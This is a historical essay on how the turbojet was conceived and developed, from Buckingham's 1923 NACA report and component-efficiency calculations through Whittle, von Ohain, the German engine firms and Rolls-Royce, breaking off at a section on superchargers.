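A compressor that raises the pressure of air fourfold without losses multiplies its absolute temperature by 4 to the power 0.286, or 1.486, so air that enters at 288 K (15 °C) warms by 140 K. Gas that enters the turbine at 1,050 K and expands back to the original pressure without losses cools by 343 K. An ideal engine would therefore have 203 K of this temperature drop left after driving the compressor.

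Real machines fall short of this. A compressor with a component efficiency of *e* needs 140/*e*, and a turbine of the same efficiency yields 343 × *e*.

| Efficiency of compressor and turbine | Compressor needs | Turbine yields | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 233 K | 206 K | −27 K |
| 64% | 219 K | 220 K | 1 K |
| 70% | 200 K | 240 K | 40 K |
| 80% | 175 K | 275 K | 100 K |
| 85% | 165 K | 292 K | 127 K |

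With components that are 60 per cent efficient, the engine cannot keep itself running, however much fuel it burns at that temperature. At 80 per cent it has a useful surplus of power, two and a half times the surplus at 70 per cent. The surplus grows this quickly because it is the difference between the power the turbine produces and the power the compressor uses. Both are large, and better components increase the first while reducing the second. NACA engineers later calculated that the same improvement, from 70 to 80 per cent, would double the overall efficiency of a jet engine at 300 miles per hour.

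Hotter gas at the turbine would also help, but the metal limits how hot the gas can be. If the components were 60 per cent efficient, the gas would have to be at about 1,190 K just to keep the engine turning.

Early gas turbines produced about as much power as their compressors consumed. The one that René Armengaud and Charles Lemale built in Paris in 1906, with 25 compressor impellers in three casings, could drive its own compressor but was too inefficient to do useful work. An engineer in the 1920s who judged by existing machines had good reason to expect that an aircraft gas turbine would do little better.

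### Buckingham's jet

The best-known calculation against jet propulsion, in the physicist Edgar Buckingham's *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, did not include a turbine. At the request of the US Army's air service, Buckingham calculated how much fuel and machinery a jet-driven aircraft would need. He finished the work at the US Bureau of Standards in March 1922, and NACA published it in 1923.

In Buckingham's scheme, a piston engine drove a piston compressor, which pumped air into a combustion chamber. Petrol burned there continuously, and the hot gas left through a nozzle. He assumed that the compressor would be 85 per cent efficient, that the chamber would lose a tenth of its heat, and that the nozzle would turn 92 per cent of the available energy into motion. The piston engine burned half a pound of fuel per horsepower each hour, which was normal for an aircraft engine. He compared this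 scheme with the same engine driving a propeller that was 70 per cent efficient.

With air compressed tenfold, his jet needed about ten times the propeller's fuel at 100 miles per hour, five times at 200, four times at 250 and three times at 350. He thought the fuel rates were probably right to within 20 per cent.

The main reason was the speed of the jet. Buckingham assumed 15 pounds of air for each pound of fuel, about the same as in an ordinary petrol engine, which leaves hardly any oxygen unburned. The gas in the chamber therefore reached more than 4,000 °F (about 2,500 K), and the jet left at roughly a mile per second (1,600 metres per second). At a flight speed of 250 miles per hour, such a jet has a propulsive efficiency of only 13 per cent. Buckingham also attributed the problem to the jet's small mass of air and very high speed.

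Buckingham's estimates for the machinery were also unfavorable. At 250 miles per hour, the engine driving the compressor would have to be about as powerful as one producing the same thrust with a propeller. He estimated that the engine and compressor together would weigh at least 50% more than an ordinary engine of the same power and have about twice as many pistons, valves and other moving parts. He saw no prospect that "jet propulsion of the sort here considered" would ever be of practical value, even to the military.

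### Which of his assumptions failed

Buckingham described 250 miles per hour as the highest flying speed then in sight, and fighters were much faster within twenty years. This underestimate alone does not explain his result, because his formula still gives a fuel consumption at 500 miles per hour about 2.3 times that of a propeller that is 70 per cent efficient. The jet he analysed would have been a poor engine at any speed aircraft reached in the Second World War.

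The choice of a piston compressor was more damaging. Buckingham knew of rotating compressors but ruled them out because they could not reach a compression ratio of 7. He wrote that lower ratios were not worth considering because fuel consumption rose so fast. His own table hardly supports this. At 250 miles per hour, a ratio of 5 took only about 6 per cent more fuel than a ratio of 10, and a ratio of 3 about a fifth more. These increases are small compared with a factor of four, and a rotating compressor would have saved a great deal of weight.

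A turbine-driven compressor could also have handled much more air than pistons could. The turbojet in the example above, with components that are 80 per cent efficient, mixes each pound of fuel with about 75 pounds of air, because a richer mixture would overheat the turbine. The extra air also makes the jet slower, which suits an aircraft better. Buckingham had considered excess air and decided that producing the jet would then take more energy than the lower jet speed saved, which was reasonable if pistons had to pump the air.

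His calculation also used air at sea-level pressure throughout. He varied the temperature from −30 to 90 °F, which changed the fuel consumption by only a few per cent. He assumed a propeller efficiency of 70 per cent at every flying speed, which was rather low for slow aircraft and ignored compressibility losses.

Buckingham calculated that if his compressor were 75 per cent efficient instead of the 85 he had assumed, total fuel consumption would rise by only 3 or 4 per cent, since most of the fuel went straight into the combustion chamber and the hot gas did not have to drive any machinery. In a turbojet, a similar drop in component efficiency could keep the engine from running. His report therefore contained almost no information about the engine that later succeeded.

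### How NACA used the report

Engineers nevertheless treated the report as a judgement on jet propulsion in general. According to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of jet research at NACA's Langley laboratory, researchers there accepted Buckingham's conclusions throughout the 1920s and early 1930s. Buckingham wrote that the only hope lay in thrust augmenters, rings around the jet that would draw in extra air and so give more thrust for the same fuel. Eastman Jacobs and James Shoemaker followed this advice and tested augmenters at Langley in 1926 and 1927, but the devices added too little thrust to justify their size and weight.

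During the same period, Sidney Vaughn, a naval supply officer at Pearl Harbor, sent NACA a proposal for a jet engine with a gas turbine. Two of Langley's engine specialists advised against it. Carlton Kemper objected that turbines were inefficient and heavy, and that the whole installation would do worse than a piston engine with a propeller. Jacobs, an aerodynamicist, replied in March 1928 that nobody could judge the system without knowing its efficiency, and suggested simple tests to measure it. Henry Reid, the head of the laboratory, sided with the engine specialists. He saw no theoretical advantage in any jet engine, except possibly for very fast military aircraft.

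That exception covered the use that the turbojet turned out to suit. But American airlines were then trying to fly reliably at 100 to 200 miles per hour, and a calculation at those speeds gave the answer Reid expected. The Bureau of Standards carried out three more studies of jet propulsion for NACA in the early 1930s, which supported Buckingham.

In January 1939 Jacobs ordered a re-examination of Buckingham's 1923 report for speeds around 500 miles per hour. His colleague Albert Sherman did the calculations, and in April 1940 six Langley engineers agreed that jet propulsion now deserved an experiment. Their design, which kept much of Buckingham's engine, used an ordinary piston engine to drive a fan inside a duct and burned fuel in the air behind the fan. The test rig used three gallons of petrol a second. The engineers showed that the system could work, but the armed services refused to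 build an aircraft for it, and the project ended in March 1943.

It is hard to say how much of this delay was due to Buckingham. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, attributes NACA's failure mainly to its committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology. Such an organisation would probably have been slow to adopt the turbojet even without Buckingham's discouraging report. But the report probably made it easier for Reid to advise NACA headquarters against further work.

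Historians have also misreported what Buckingham calculated. NASA (2023), in a history of its Cleveland engine laboratory, says he calculated that a jet would use five times as much fuel as a propeller at 250 miles per hour, but that was his figure for the slower aircraft of his day. *Exploring Unknown Technology* says he assumed that aircraft turbines would be as heavy as industrial ones, but his scheme had no turbine.

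### The objection from weight

Even a gas turbine that ran well might weigh too much to fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* reports that, according to Vladimir Pavlecka, a Douglas engineer who wanted to build one for aircraft, Adolph Meyer did not believe anyone could make it light enough. Meyer was chief engineer of Brown-Boveri, a Swiss company that was a leader in gas turbines.

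Popular histories often cite a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences for the same view. They usually say that the committee estimated in 1940 that a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with 1.1 pounds for an aircraft piston engine, and concluded that it was hardly feasible for aeroplanes. These figures come mostly from secondhand accounts and need some caution. The committee's report, *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), was about ships, as its title indicates.

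The Academy's committee also favoured gas turbines for ships. *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950) traces the committee's origin to a very enthusiastic account of Swiss work on gas turbines that a naval officer, Warren Noble, sent home in 1938. The US Navy asked the Academy for advice on whether to use them. After almost two years the committee recommended a development programme, including a test turbine that could run continuously at 1,500 °F (about 1,090 K). The Navy ordered its first experimental unit in December 1940.

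A weight of 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower would have been plausible for a ship's engine. Simpson and Sawyer, both naval officers, put the steam machinery of a destroyer at about 16 pounds per horsepower. They write that a gas turbine with comparable fuel economy would weigh nearly as much, because it would need large heat exchangers. Yet they considered 2 pounds per horsepower a conservative figure for gas turbines adapted from turboprop aircraft engines. Those engines were expected to last only 500 hours, which was enough for an aircraft but not for most other uses. Much of the weight therefore came from requirements that an aircraft engine did not have to meet.

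If the committee did rule out gas turbines for aircraft in its report of 10 June 1940, a flight had already proved it wrong more than nine months earlier. The Heinkel 178, powered by a Hans von Ohain turbojet with about 1,100 pounds of thrust, flew in Germany on 27 August 1939. The flight was secret, so the committee could not have taken it into account.

### Griffith's aerofoils

The theoretical case for the gas turbine began with a theory of its blades. In 1920 W. J. Stern of the British Air Ministry's laboratory reported unfavourably on a gas turbine to drive a propeller, judging it largely by the compressors then in use. In *An Aerodynamic Theory of Turbine Design* (1926), Alan Arnold Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough argued that those compressors performed poorly because their blades were running stalled. The air met the blades at too steep an angle and broke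 away from the surface, as it does from a wing tilted too far. Griffith proposed to treat each blade as a small aerofoil and to choose its shape and angle for high lift and low drag.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. A moving compressor blade obeys the same formula as the propeller section in the previous section, if *t* now stands for the speed of the air through the duct divided by the speed of the blade. When the two speeds are equal, *t* is 1 and the formula becomes

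efficiency = (1 − 1/k) / (1 + 1/k),

where *k* is the blade's lift divided by its drag. A stalled blade with a *k* of 4 is 60 per cent efficient, while a good aerofoil with a *k* of 20 is 90 per cent efficient. A complete compressor does worse than this, since it also has fixed blades and the air leaks and rubs against the casing. But the range covers the difference between a gas turbine that cannot run and one with power to spare.

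Griffith's argument gave engineers an independent reason to expect better components, because it drew on aerofoil theory that researchers had developed and tested on wings. A multistage compressor was still hard to build. Each row of blades raises the pressure only a little and must deliver air to the next at the right speed and angle, so an error in one row can spoil the flow in the rows behind it. Griffith and his colleague Hayne Constant worked on such compressors for many years with limited success. They wanted a turbine that would drive a propeller, so Griffith's case for the gas turbine did not rest on the propeller's limit, which would have applied to his engine too.

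### Whittle's case for height and speed

In 1928, Frank Whittle, a 21-year-old cadet at the Royal Air Force college at Cranwell, wrote a thesis on future developments in aircraft design. He argued that an aircraft would have to fly very high to go both fast and far, and he considered speeds of about 500 miles per hour in air less than a quarter as dense as at sea level.

Lift and drag both depend on the density of the air times the square of the speed. In air a quarter as dense, an aircraft has to fly twice as fast to carry its weight, but its drag is the same. Ignoring compressibility, the thrust needed to fly at 250 miles per hour at sea level is therefore enough for 500 at about 40,000 feet. Piston engines lose power in thin air, so Whittle looked at other sources of power, including rockets and gas turbines that drove propellers. He had not yet thought of using a gas turbine to produce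 a jet.

In 1929 Frank Whittle considered a piston engine that drove a fan in a duct, with fuel burning behind the fan, much like the system NACA built a decade later. He found it had little advantage over an ordinary engine. He then replaced the piston engine with a turbine, which gave him the turbojet, and applied for a patent in January 1930. It took him years more to find backers.

Whittle knew the usual objection that compressors and turbines were too inefficient. He later wrote, in a passage that NASA quotes, that there was "a curious tendency to take it for granted" that low efficiencies were inevitable. He was convinced that both components could be made much more efficient. He also saw three advantages that a gas turbine would have in a jet aircraft but not on the ground.

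The cold at high altitude favoured the turbojet, because cold air takes less work to compress. The standard temperature at 36,000 feet is 217 K. With components that are 80 per cent efficient, the compressor in the earlier example needs 132 K there instead of 175 K, which raises the surplus from 100 K to 143 K. Even 60 per cent efficiency leaves a surplus of 30 K, so an engine that cannot run at sea level could run at that height, though it could not get there under its own power. Buckingham's jet had no such narrow surplus, so cold air had made little difference to it.

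The aircraft's forward speed also helps compress the air, because air gains pressure when the intake slows it down. At 250 miles per hour near the ground, the pressure rises by at most 8 per cent. At 250 metres per second (about 560 miles per hour) and 36,000 feet, it can rise by 60 per cent, which raises a compression ratio of 4 to 6.4. Buckingham had allowed for this effect too and found it saved less than 2 per cent of the fuel at the speeds he considered.

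Finally, the turbine has to drive only the compressor. In a power station, all the useful energy passes through the turbine blades, which lose some of it, but in a turbojet the energy for thrust comes from gas expanding through a nozzle. If the nozzle is as efficient as Buckingham assumed, the sea-level engine with components that are 80 per cent efficient has 121 K left for the jet instead of 100 K.

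NASA's history disputes Constant's view that superior knowledge of aerodynamics led Whittle and von Ohain to the turbojet, and finds little evidence that losses at the propeller tips influenced either of them. If so, Whittle's calculation fits the second half of Constant's definition of presumptive anomaly, the prediction that a different system will do a much better job. The calculation depended on aircraft flying fast and high, not on how propellers performed in those conditions.

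### Why the calculations disagreed

Applying Buckingham's comparison to a turbojet shows the effect of the different assumptions. The following table gives the turbojet's fuel consumption as a multiple of that of Buckingham's piston engine with a 70 per cent propeller, at the same thrust power. The compression ratio is again 4 and the turbine temperature 1,050 K. The calculation uses Buckingham's figure for the nozzle and ignores losses in the intake and the combustion chamber, so it slightly understates the turbojet's fuel consumption.

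| Efficiency of compressor and turbine | 250 mph at sea level | 560 mph at 36,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | does not run | 2.1 |
| 70% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Engineers could calculate correctly and still get different results, depending on the speeds and components they assumed. With those of the early 1920s, they would have found that a turbojet could not run, or that it used several times as much fuel as a propeller. With Whittle's speeds and good components, they would have found that it used about the same amount. The propeller efficiency of 70 per cent is also reasonable for the faster aircraft, because it flies at Mach 0.85, where Delano and Carmel's thick-bladed propeller was already well below its best efficiency.

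The choice of flight speed and altitude depended partly on what customers wanted. Whittle was thinking about an aircraft that nobody had ordered, while NACA's engineers worked for airlines and armed services that had no plans to fly at 500 miles per hour. The piston engine was the right choice for those customers.

In 1930 nobody could settle by calculation how efficient the components would be. Griffith's theory gave good reason to expect more than 60 per cent, but it did not show that a compressor light enough for an aircraft would reach 80. Whittle's design therefore met the requirement of a calculated alternative only if one assumed an efficiency he had not yet achieved. In 1928 Jacobs had suggested the sensible next step, which was to build something simple and measure it.

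## Outsider inventors and the engine firms

Most of the turbojet's first funders were outside the aircraft engine industry. A London investment firm paid for Frank Whittle's first engine, and the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel paid for Hans von Ohain's. Engine companies took over later, and by the end of the Second World War they were building nearly all the jet engines in production. Historians disagree about how much credit each group deserves, partly because some ask who conceived the engine and others ask who made it work.

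### Whittle's search for money

Whittle took his idea to the British Air Ministry in 1929. Griffith, the author of the aerofoil theory of turbine blades, advised the ministry that the engine was not worth further attention, according to a review published by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers. Whittle's superiors in the Royal Air Force generally supported him, but the established engine makers ignored him, according to *Jet Man*, a book review in The Past.

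The ministry didn't keep Whittle's patent secret, so it became public in April 1931. The University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* records that the German Trade Commission in London bought copies and distributed them to research institutes, engine makers and aircraft makers in Germany. But the engine companies did nothing with the idea for several years. In January 1935 Whittle let the patent lapse, because the ministry would not pay the £5 renewal fee and he was short of money.

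Later that year two former RAF officers, Rolf Dudley-Williams and James Tinling, offered to find Whittle backers. They took the proposal to Mogens Bramson, an independent consulting engineer, who spent two weeks studying it and then approached the investment firm O. T. Falk and Partners. The firm sent Lancelot Law Whyte, a financier and theoretical physicist. Falk would invest only if an independent engineer reported favourably. Whittle wanted as few people as possible to know the details, so he insisted that Bramson write the report. Engineering Case Library's *This Must Be Done!* reprints the report with Bramson's recollections from 1968.

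Bramson gave up the small share he could have claimed for bringing the two sides together. But he was already enthusiastic about the engine, and he admitted that his knowledge of thermodynamics was rusty when he first saw the proposal. His report was therefore a less independent check than the investors had asked for.

### What Bramson checked

Bramson signed the report on 8 October 1935. Whittle had no engine or detailed drawings, so Bramson could check only Whittle's calculations and design proposals. These were for a very small aircraft, weighing 2,000 pounds, that would fly at 500 miles per hour at 69,000 feet, where the air is one sixteenth as dense as at sea level.

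Whittle assumed that drag would be one eighteenth of the aircraft's weight, or 111 pounds. The jet would leave the engine at 2,320 feet per second while the aircraft flew at 733. Each pound of air passing through the engine per second would then give

(2,320 − 733) / 32.2 = 49.3 pounds of thrust,

where 32.2 is the acceleration due to gravity in feet per second squared. The engine therefore needed 2.25 pounds of air per second. Because the air was so thin, only 148 horsepower of thrust power would be enough to fly at 500 miles per hour, but the compressor would take about 300.

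The engine would turn 35.8 per cent of the fuel's heat into energy in the jet, and 48 per cent of that energy would become useful thrust power, giving an overall efficiency of 17.2 per cent. At 125 miles per hour near the ground, overall efficiency would be about 4.5 per cent, roughly a quarter of what Buckingham's piston engine and propeller would have achieved, so the proposal made sense only for an aircraft that flew high and fast.

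Whittle had assumed a compressor efficiency of 80 per cent and a turbine efficiency of 75. Published tests of a comparable compressor had reached 73 per cent. Auguste Rateau, a French authority on turbines, had written that designers could count on 82 per cent, and the British Thomson-Houston company, a maker of steam turbines, was said to have measured 76 and 82. Bramson thought 80 per cent was probable but by no means certain, and he was confident of 70 to 75.

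He then repeated the calculation with both components only 60 per cent efficient, which addressed the usual objection to gas turbines. Overall efficiency at 69,000 feet dropped to 9.1 per cent, and the engine would have to handle about twice as much air, but the aircraft could still fly. Near the ground, it would have enough thrust only if the turbine blades ran hotter.

Bramson was less sure about the mechanical design. The edge of the compressor rotor would move at 1,470 feet per second, compared with 1,250 in the fastest compressors known to British Thomson-Houston's designers. Stress grows with the square of speed, so it would be about 38 per cent higher. He considered the combined heat and stress at the roots of the turbine blades the most serious problem and thought the first engine might not overcome every difficulty. He recommended that a specialist in turbines and compressors check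 the designs before anyone built them.

Bramson argued in the report for a new engine because a piston engine could not keep its power at 69,000 feet. The supercharger (a compressor that feeds the engine with denser air) would itself take too much power, and the propeller would have to be too large to be practical. Pilots already knew that engines lost power as they climbed, but no aeroplane had reached that height, so this was still a predicted failure in Constant's sense. Its cause was thin air rather than compressibility, and the report does not mention propeller tips approaching the speed of sound. Bramson also overlooked what compressibility might do to the aircraft. At 69,000 feet, 500 miles per hour is about Mach 0.75, yet he accepted Whittle's figure for drag on the evidence of gliders of the time, which flew far more slowly.

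### Power Jets

Falk, the Air Ministry, Whittle and his two partners agreed terms based on the report, and the new company, Power Jets, began work in 1936. Falk put in £2,000 at once, towards a planned capital of £10,000. The ministry, which thought the engine unlikely ever to have a military use, kept the right to use the patents for free. Whittle was still an RAF officer in his final year of engineering at Cambridge and had permission to spend six hours a week on the company.

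Power Jets had no factory that could make the engine. *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani, Mastrogiorgio and Carignani, 2024) traces the engine's main parts to existing industries. British Thomson-Houston worked with Whittle on the turbine, and the Scottish firm Laidlaw, Drew & Company, which made industrial burners, helped with the combustion chamber. The compressor resembled the superchargers of piston engines. Whittle's engine first ran on its own power on 12 April 1937.

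The government became more helpful once the engine was running. Power Jets received £1.3 million from the government between 1939 and the end of 1943, according to Giffard's book, as cited in Budrass's (2018) review of it, *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*. Russell, who reviewed the book for the RAF, also points to work by the historian Andrew Nahum on the considerable official support Whittle received. The familiar story of official neglect therefore fits the years before 1936 but not the war. Whittle's engine first flew on 15 May 1941, in a small aircraft built by Gloster.

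### Von Ohain and Heinkel

Von Ohain was a physics student at the University of Göttingen when he began thinking about a jet engine in 1933. He paid Max Hahn, a mechanic at a local garage, to build a model. Much of the fuel burned in the turbine and exhaust instead of the combustion chamber, and the model never ran without a motor to keep it turning.

Von Ohain's professor, Robert Pohl, thought the idea was sound and wrote a letter recommending him to Ernst Heinkel, who was known for his interest in very fast aircraft. Heinkel hired von Ohain in 1936, and Hahn went with him. They worked in a small development unit separate from the main aircraft works, and Heinkel paid most of the costs himself.

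For their next engine they burned hydrogen, which ignites easily and burns very fast, so they could test the compressor and turbine before solving the combustion problem that had made the garage model fail. According to Cattani and colleagues, the hydrogen engine ran about a month before Whittle's, but the order is uncertain because their source is von Ohain's own 1979 account. The tests were also not equivalent, because Whittle's engine already burned liquid fuel, as an aircraft engine would have to.

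Von Ohain's team then built a liquid-fuel engine, which powered the Heinkel 178 on its first flight on 27 August 1939 (Budrass dates the flight to 28 August). Heinkel had an aircraft to show officials but nothing ready for military use. For several years the company concentrated on demonstration engines that might attract funding, against von Ohain's wishes.

Giffard counts about thirty people on Heinkel's project by 1940, while Budrass found staff records showing 295 in April 1941, when Heinkel set up a separate company for the work. Both figures could be right because they are for different dates. The later figure is close to the size of Power Jets.

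### Wagner and the German engine firms

Herbert Wagner, the head of aircraft development at Junkers, began a third project in 1936. He was a former professor of aeronautics and an expert on aircraft structures. His engine had an axial compressor, in which air flows straight through successive rows of blades. Whittle and von Ohain used a centrifugal compressor, which flings the air outwards from a spinning wheel. The axial type is narrower and can be more efficient, but is harder to design.

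Wagner worked in Junkers's aircraft division, which was separate from its engine division. His project and von Ohain's were secret from each other. Much of Wagner's team later moved to Heinkel and continued developing his engine there as the HeS 30, while Wagner turned to guided weapons. The German Air Ministry preferred the axial engines that Junkers's engine division and BMW had begun.

Those two companies had started work at the urging of Helmut Schelp, an official in the ministry. At Junkers, Anselm Franz, a supercharger specialist from the engine division, led the design of the Jumo 004, which powered the Messerschmitt 262 fighter. Budrass reports that when Junkers sold a production licence to Japan in 1944, it put its development costs at 15.2 million marks, or about £1.4 million. Junkers had a reason to choose a large figure, because it was justifying a high price. Even so, the project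 clearly cost much more than Whittle's first investors could have paid.

Official interest in Germany also began early. In February 1939, six months before the Heinkel 178 flew, the ministry planned to spend about 25 million marks (£2.27 million) on turbojets and rocket engines over the next two years. Budrass compares this with the £1.3 million for Power Jets. But the German figure was for planned spending and included rockets, so it is better evidence of serious interest in the new engines than of higher spending on turbojets.

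### The late start in the United States

In 1941 the United States had no engine of its own comparable to Whittle's. A few months after Whittle's engine flew, the British Air Ministry sent the US Army Air Forces two engines, drawings, and two technicians to help begin production. General Electric, which had long experience with turbines and turbine-driven superchargers, took on the work. General Electric's I-16 and Rolls-Royce's Welland both came from a design Whittle made in 1940 (Jones 2013, *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet*).

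Negrel asks why NACA had not done the work itself, since it had the theoretical knowledge for a serious study. He finds that lower-level staff proposed research on jets but their superiors stifled it. The agency had concentrated on aerodynamics since the late 1920s, after winning the Collier Trophy, a prestigious aviation award, which left less money and attention for other fields. Its leaders also kept manufacturers off the main committee until 1945, even though the aircraft industry had grown large enough to do much of its own research.

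NACA then lost its chance to catch up when General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, kept it out of the American work on Whittle's engine. Manufacturers used NACA's record on jets to criticise the agency, and at Senate subcommittee hearings it took most of the blame for the country's lag in propulsion. Negrel thinks this record also counted against NACA in 1958, when the government replaced it with NASA.

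His explanation fits the earlier episode, when Langley's managers rejected Sidney Vaughn's proposal instead of running the simple tests Jacobs had suggested. But NACA's structure cannot explain why American engine companies, which were organized differently, had no turbojet either. Like NACA, these companies had customers whose needs piston engines met well. Giffard judges the American record less harshly, because the country's emphasis on development prepared its industry for postwar production.

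### Who saw the need for a new engine

Constant uses the two predictions, that propellers would perform badly at high speed and that a turbojet would perform well, to explain who created the new engine. According to Budrass's summary, Whittle, von Ohain, Wagner and Schelp knew enough aerodynamics to understand both predictions, and none of them belonged to the piston-engine industry.

The inventors' careers and backers support Constant's claim about outsiders. Falk was an investment firm, while Heinkel and Wagner's division at Junkers both made aircraft. The German engine companies could have read Whittle's patent in 1931, so the basic idea was available to them, but they had no reason to think it worth the money. Constant would expect this of firms with a successful piston engine to improve.

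Bramson's recollections suggest one way specialists went wrong. He had doubted any project with a gas turbine because all earlier attempts had failed. His doubts disappeared when he realised that those turbines had to deliver their power through a shaft, whereas Whittle wanted most of the energy left in the exhaust. Griffith knew far more about turbines than Bramson, but he was trying to drive a propeller and judged Whittle's engine a poor way to use a turbine.

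Griffith is also a difficulty for Constant's explanation. He knew both aerodynamics and turbines and worked at a government research establishment, not an engine company, yet he advised against the turbojet. Similarly, researchers at NACA's Langley laboratory knew as much about compressibility as anyone in the world. If such knowledge had been enough, Langley should have been one of the first places to propose a turbojet. Being an outsider was not enough either, since NACA also heard from outsiders whose proposals came to nothing. Whittle combined technical knowledge and an outsider's position with an interest in aircraft that would fly much higher and faster than any customer had asked for.

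The best evidence that German designers worried about propeller losses comes from March 1938, when Willy Messerschmitt told the German Air Ministry that he would not use a planned 24-cylinder, 2,350-horsepower piston engine in his fighters even if it were available. His reasons, according to Budrass, were the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound, the falling efficiency of propellers, and the engine's weight. This reasoning is close to Constant's account, and it came from one of Germany's leading aircraft designers. But von Ohain and Wagner had started two years earlier, so Messerschmitt's argument can help explain the ministry's support for turbojets but not their invention.

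### Who made the engine usable

Giffard focuses mainly on what happened after the invention. She argues that established aero-engine firms were the most successful at turning the turbojet into a usable machine, because they had skilled designers, test equipment and experience in precision manufacturing. The British record strongly supports her argument.

In 1940 the government chose Rover, a large car manufacturer, to produce Whittle's W.2B engine in quantity. Rover knew how to make piston engines, but according to Cattani and colleagues, it had no experience with the heat-resistant materials the W.2B needed or the tools for working them. Whittle complained that Rover could not deliver parts of sufficient quality, and relations between Rover and Whittle's company became hostile.

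Rolls-Royce had begun its own work on gas turbines in 1939, when Ernest Hives, the head of its aero-engine division, recruited Griffith. Griffith designed an elaborate axial engine that the company struggled to get running. In August 1940 Hives visited Power Jets with Stanley Hooker, a supercharger expert. Whittle's engine looked crude, but Hooker later called it a "vision of simplicity" compared with Griffith's. Rolls-Royce began making difficult parts for Power Jets in 1941 and became a partner in a new engine design in January 1942.

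At the end of that year Rolls-Royce gave Rover a tank-engine factory in exchange for Rover's jet factory at Barnoldswick. Hooker took charge of the engineers there and organised them as Rolls-Royce organised its piston-engine work, with separate groups for design, mechanical development and performance. Nearly 2,000 people now worked on making the W.2B reliable. Hooker's knowledge of superchargers was directly useful because the W.2B, like a supercharger, had a centrifugal compressor. Better metals and combustion equipment also helped, and the engine soon went into production as the Welland.

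Power Jets never became a large producer. Giffard attributes this to its habit of treating production as routine work that followed from the real invention. Cattani and colleagues add that it could not manufacture the main parts of its own engine. Budrass reads the company's long patent disputes more sympathetically, because Power Jets had to cooperate with a much stronger partner whose intentions it could not be sure of. Its suspicions had some basis. In 1943 Rolls-Royce withdrew from an agreement to produce the Power Jets W.2/500 and began its own engine, the Derwent. The Derwent used the W.2/500's compressor and turbine, and Rolls-Royce designed it without consulting Power Jets much. The government nationalised Power Jets in 1944.

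Both the inventors and the engine companies contributed to the Derwent, so evidence about who made the jet usable does not establish who conceived it. Despite its manufacturing skill, Rolls-Royce might not have built a turbojet without Whittle's running engine, and Whittle, though he came first, might not have been able to produce one in quantity. The engine companies also made large commitments only after the inventors had made small ones. Rolls-Royce hired Griffith on the basis of theory, but it gave the turbojet a factory and a large staff only after Hives had seen Whittle's engine.

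Budrass concludes that Giffard's evidence supports Constant more than it refutes him, since she describes British firms and officials who were slow to understand what the turbojet could do. Giffard (2018) replies in *What is technical success?* that Budrass misses the purpose of her book, which was to criticise histories that centre on invention, including Constant's, and to make the problem of production central instead. Much of their dispute concerns German engines and why Germany built them rather than who had the idea, and on that question Budrass is probably right that Giffard's account is compatible with Constant's.

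### How the lone inventor became the standard story

Giffard also argues that people had reasons after the war to emphasise individual inventors. British politicians celebrated Whittle as a national genius and hoped that his fame would help to sell engines abroad. Budrass is convinced by her account of how Americans came to pair Whittle with von Ohain. American companies had begun with Whittle's design, and crediting a second inventor made Britain's claim to the invention less exclusive. Von Ohain, Schelp and Wagner had all moved to the United States, so its armed forces and industry had an interest in praising German work.

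The central facts of the story are true, despite its political uses. Whittle patented a turbojet in 1930, and von Ohain designed the engine of the first jet aircraft. But it is misleading to suggest that either man worked alone. In 1970 Whittle, his patent agent W. E. P. Johnson, and Whyte signed a statement saying that Bramson had never received the credit he deserved. They added that he had formed his favourable judgement despite much adverse expert opinion.

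### From piston engines to three kinds of jet

Rolls-Royce's later history shows that an established firm could carry over a lot from the old technology. Cattani and colleagues trace its work on the turbojet, turboprop and turbofan, using archives, company histories and engineers' memoirs. They find that the company repeatedly moved people and working methods from piston engines to the new projects, and reused existing parts or designs.

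The company built its first turboprop, the Trent, by adding a propeller and a gearbox to one of its turbojets. The team at Derby used its experience with piston engines to design the gearbox, and the team at Barnoldswick supplied the knowledge of jets. For the next turboprop, the Clyde, engineers scaled up the supercharger of the Merlin, the company's most famous piston engine, and used it as the second part of the compressor. The Clyde never earned a profit, and Hives cancelled it in 1949, but its designers applied what they had learned to the much simpler Dart, which stayed in production for about forty years.

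The turbofan depended less on parts from other machines than on Rolls-Royce's experience with jets. Griffith had proposed such engines since the early 1930s, and the company returned to the idea in 1946. Geoffrey Wilde, who had worked on Merlin superchargers during the war, led the design of the Conway's compressor. The Conway first ran in 1952 and became the first turbofan to enter service.

Cattani and colleagues conclude that a firm can move its resources into a new technology most effectively when it knows many of the parts and how to fit them together. This explains why Rolls-Royce did better than Rover or Power Jets. But they chose one very successful company and, as they acknowledge, used the case to develop a theory, not to test it. Curtiss-Wright in the United States also had extensive experience with piston engines, and more with civil aircraft than Rolls-Royce, yet did not become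 a leading maker of jet engines.

In June 1945 Hives warned his board that turbojets were relatively simple to design and produce, so Rolls-Royce should expect strong competition. The company usually relied on products too difficult for others to make profitably. He thought it fortunate that jet engines were likely to become more complicated.

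## Superchargers, turbocompound engines and turboprops

Most of the firms that later built jets spent the 1930s and 1940s improving piston engines, with great success. A typical aircraft engine weighed 2 to 6 pounds per horsepower in 1915 and about 1 pound by 1945, according to Price's *Developments of Aero-Engine in War 1915 to 1950*. Piston engines lost power in the thin air at high altitude, and propellers lost efficiency near the speed of sound. Engine designers overcame most of the power loss, but they could do little about the propeller's loss of efficiency, which NACA's thin, slow-turning propellers had only moved to a higher speed.

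### Thin air and the supercharger

A piston engine's power depends on the mass of air it takes in at each stroke, because that determines how much fuel it can burn. At 20,000 feet the air is about half as dense as at sea level, so an engine without a supercharger produces about half its sea-level power. A supercharger compresses the air before it enters the cylinders. Most were centrifugal, like Whittle's compressor, and used a spinning wheel called an impeller.

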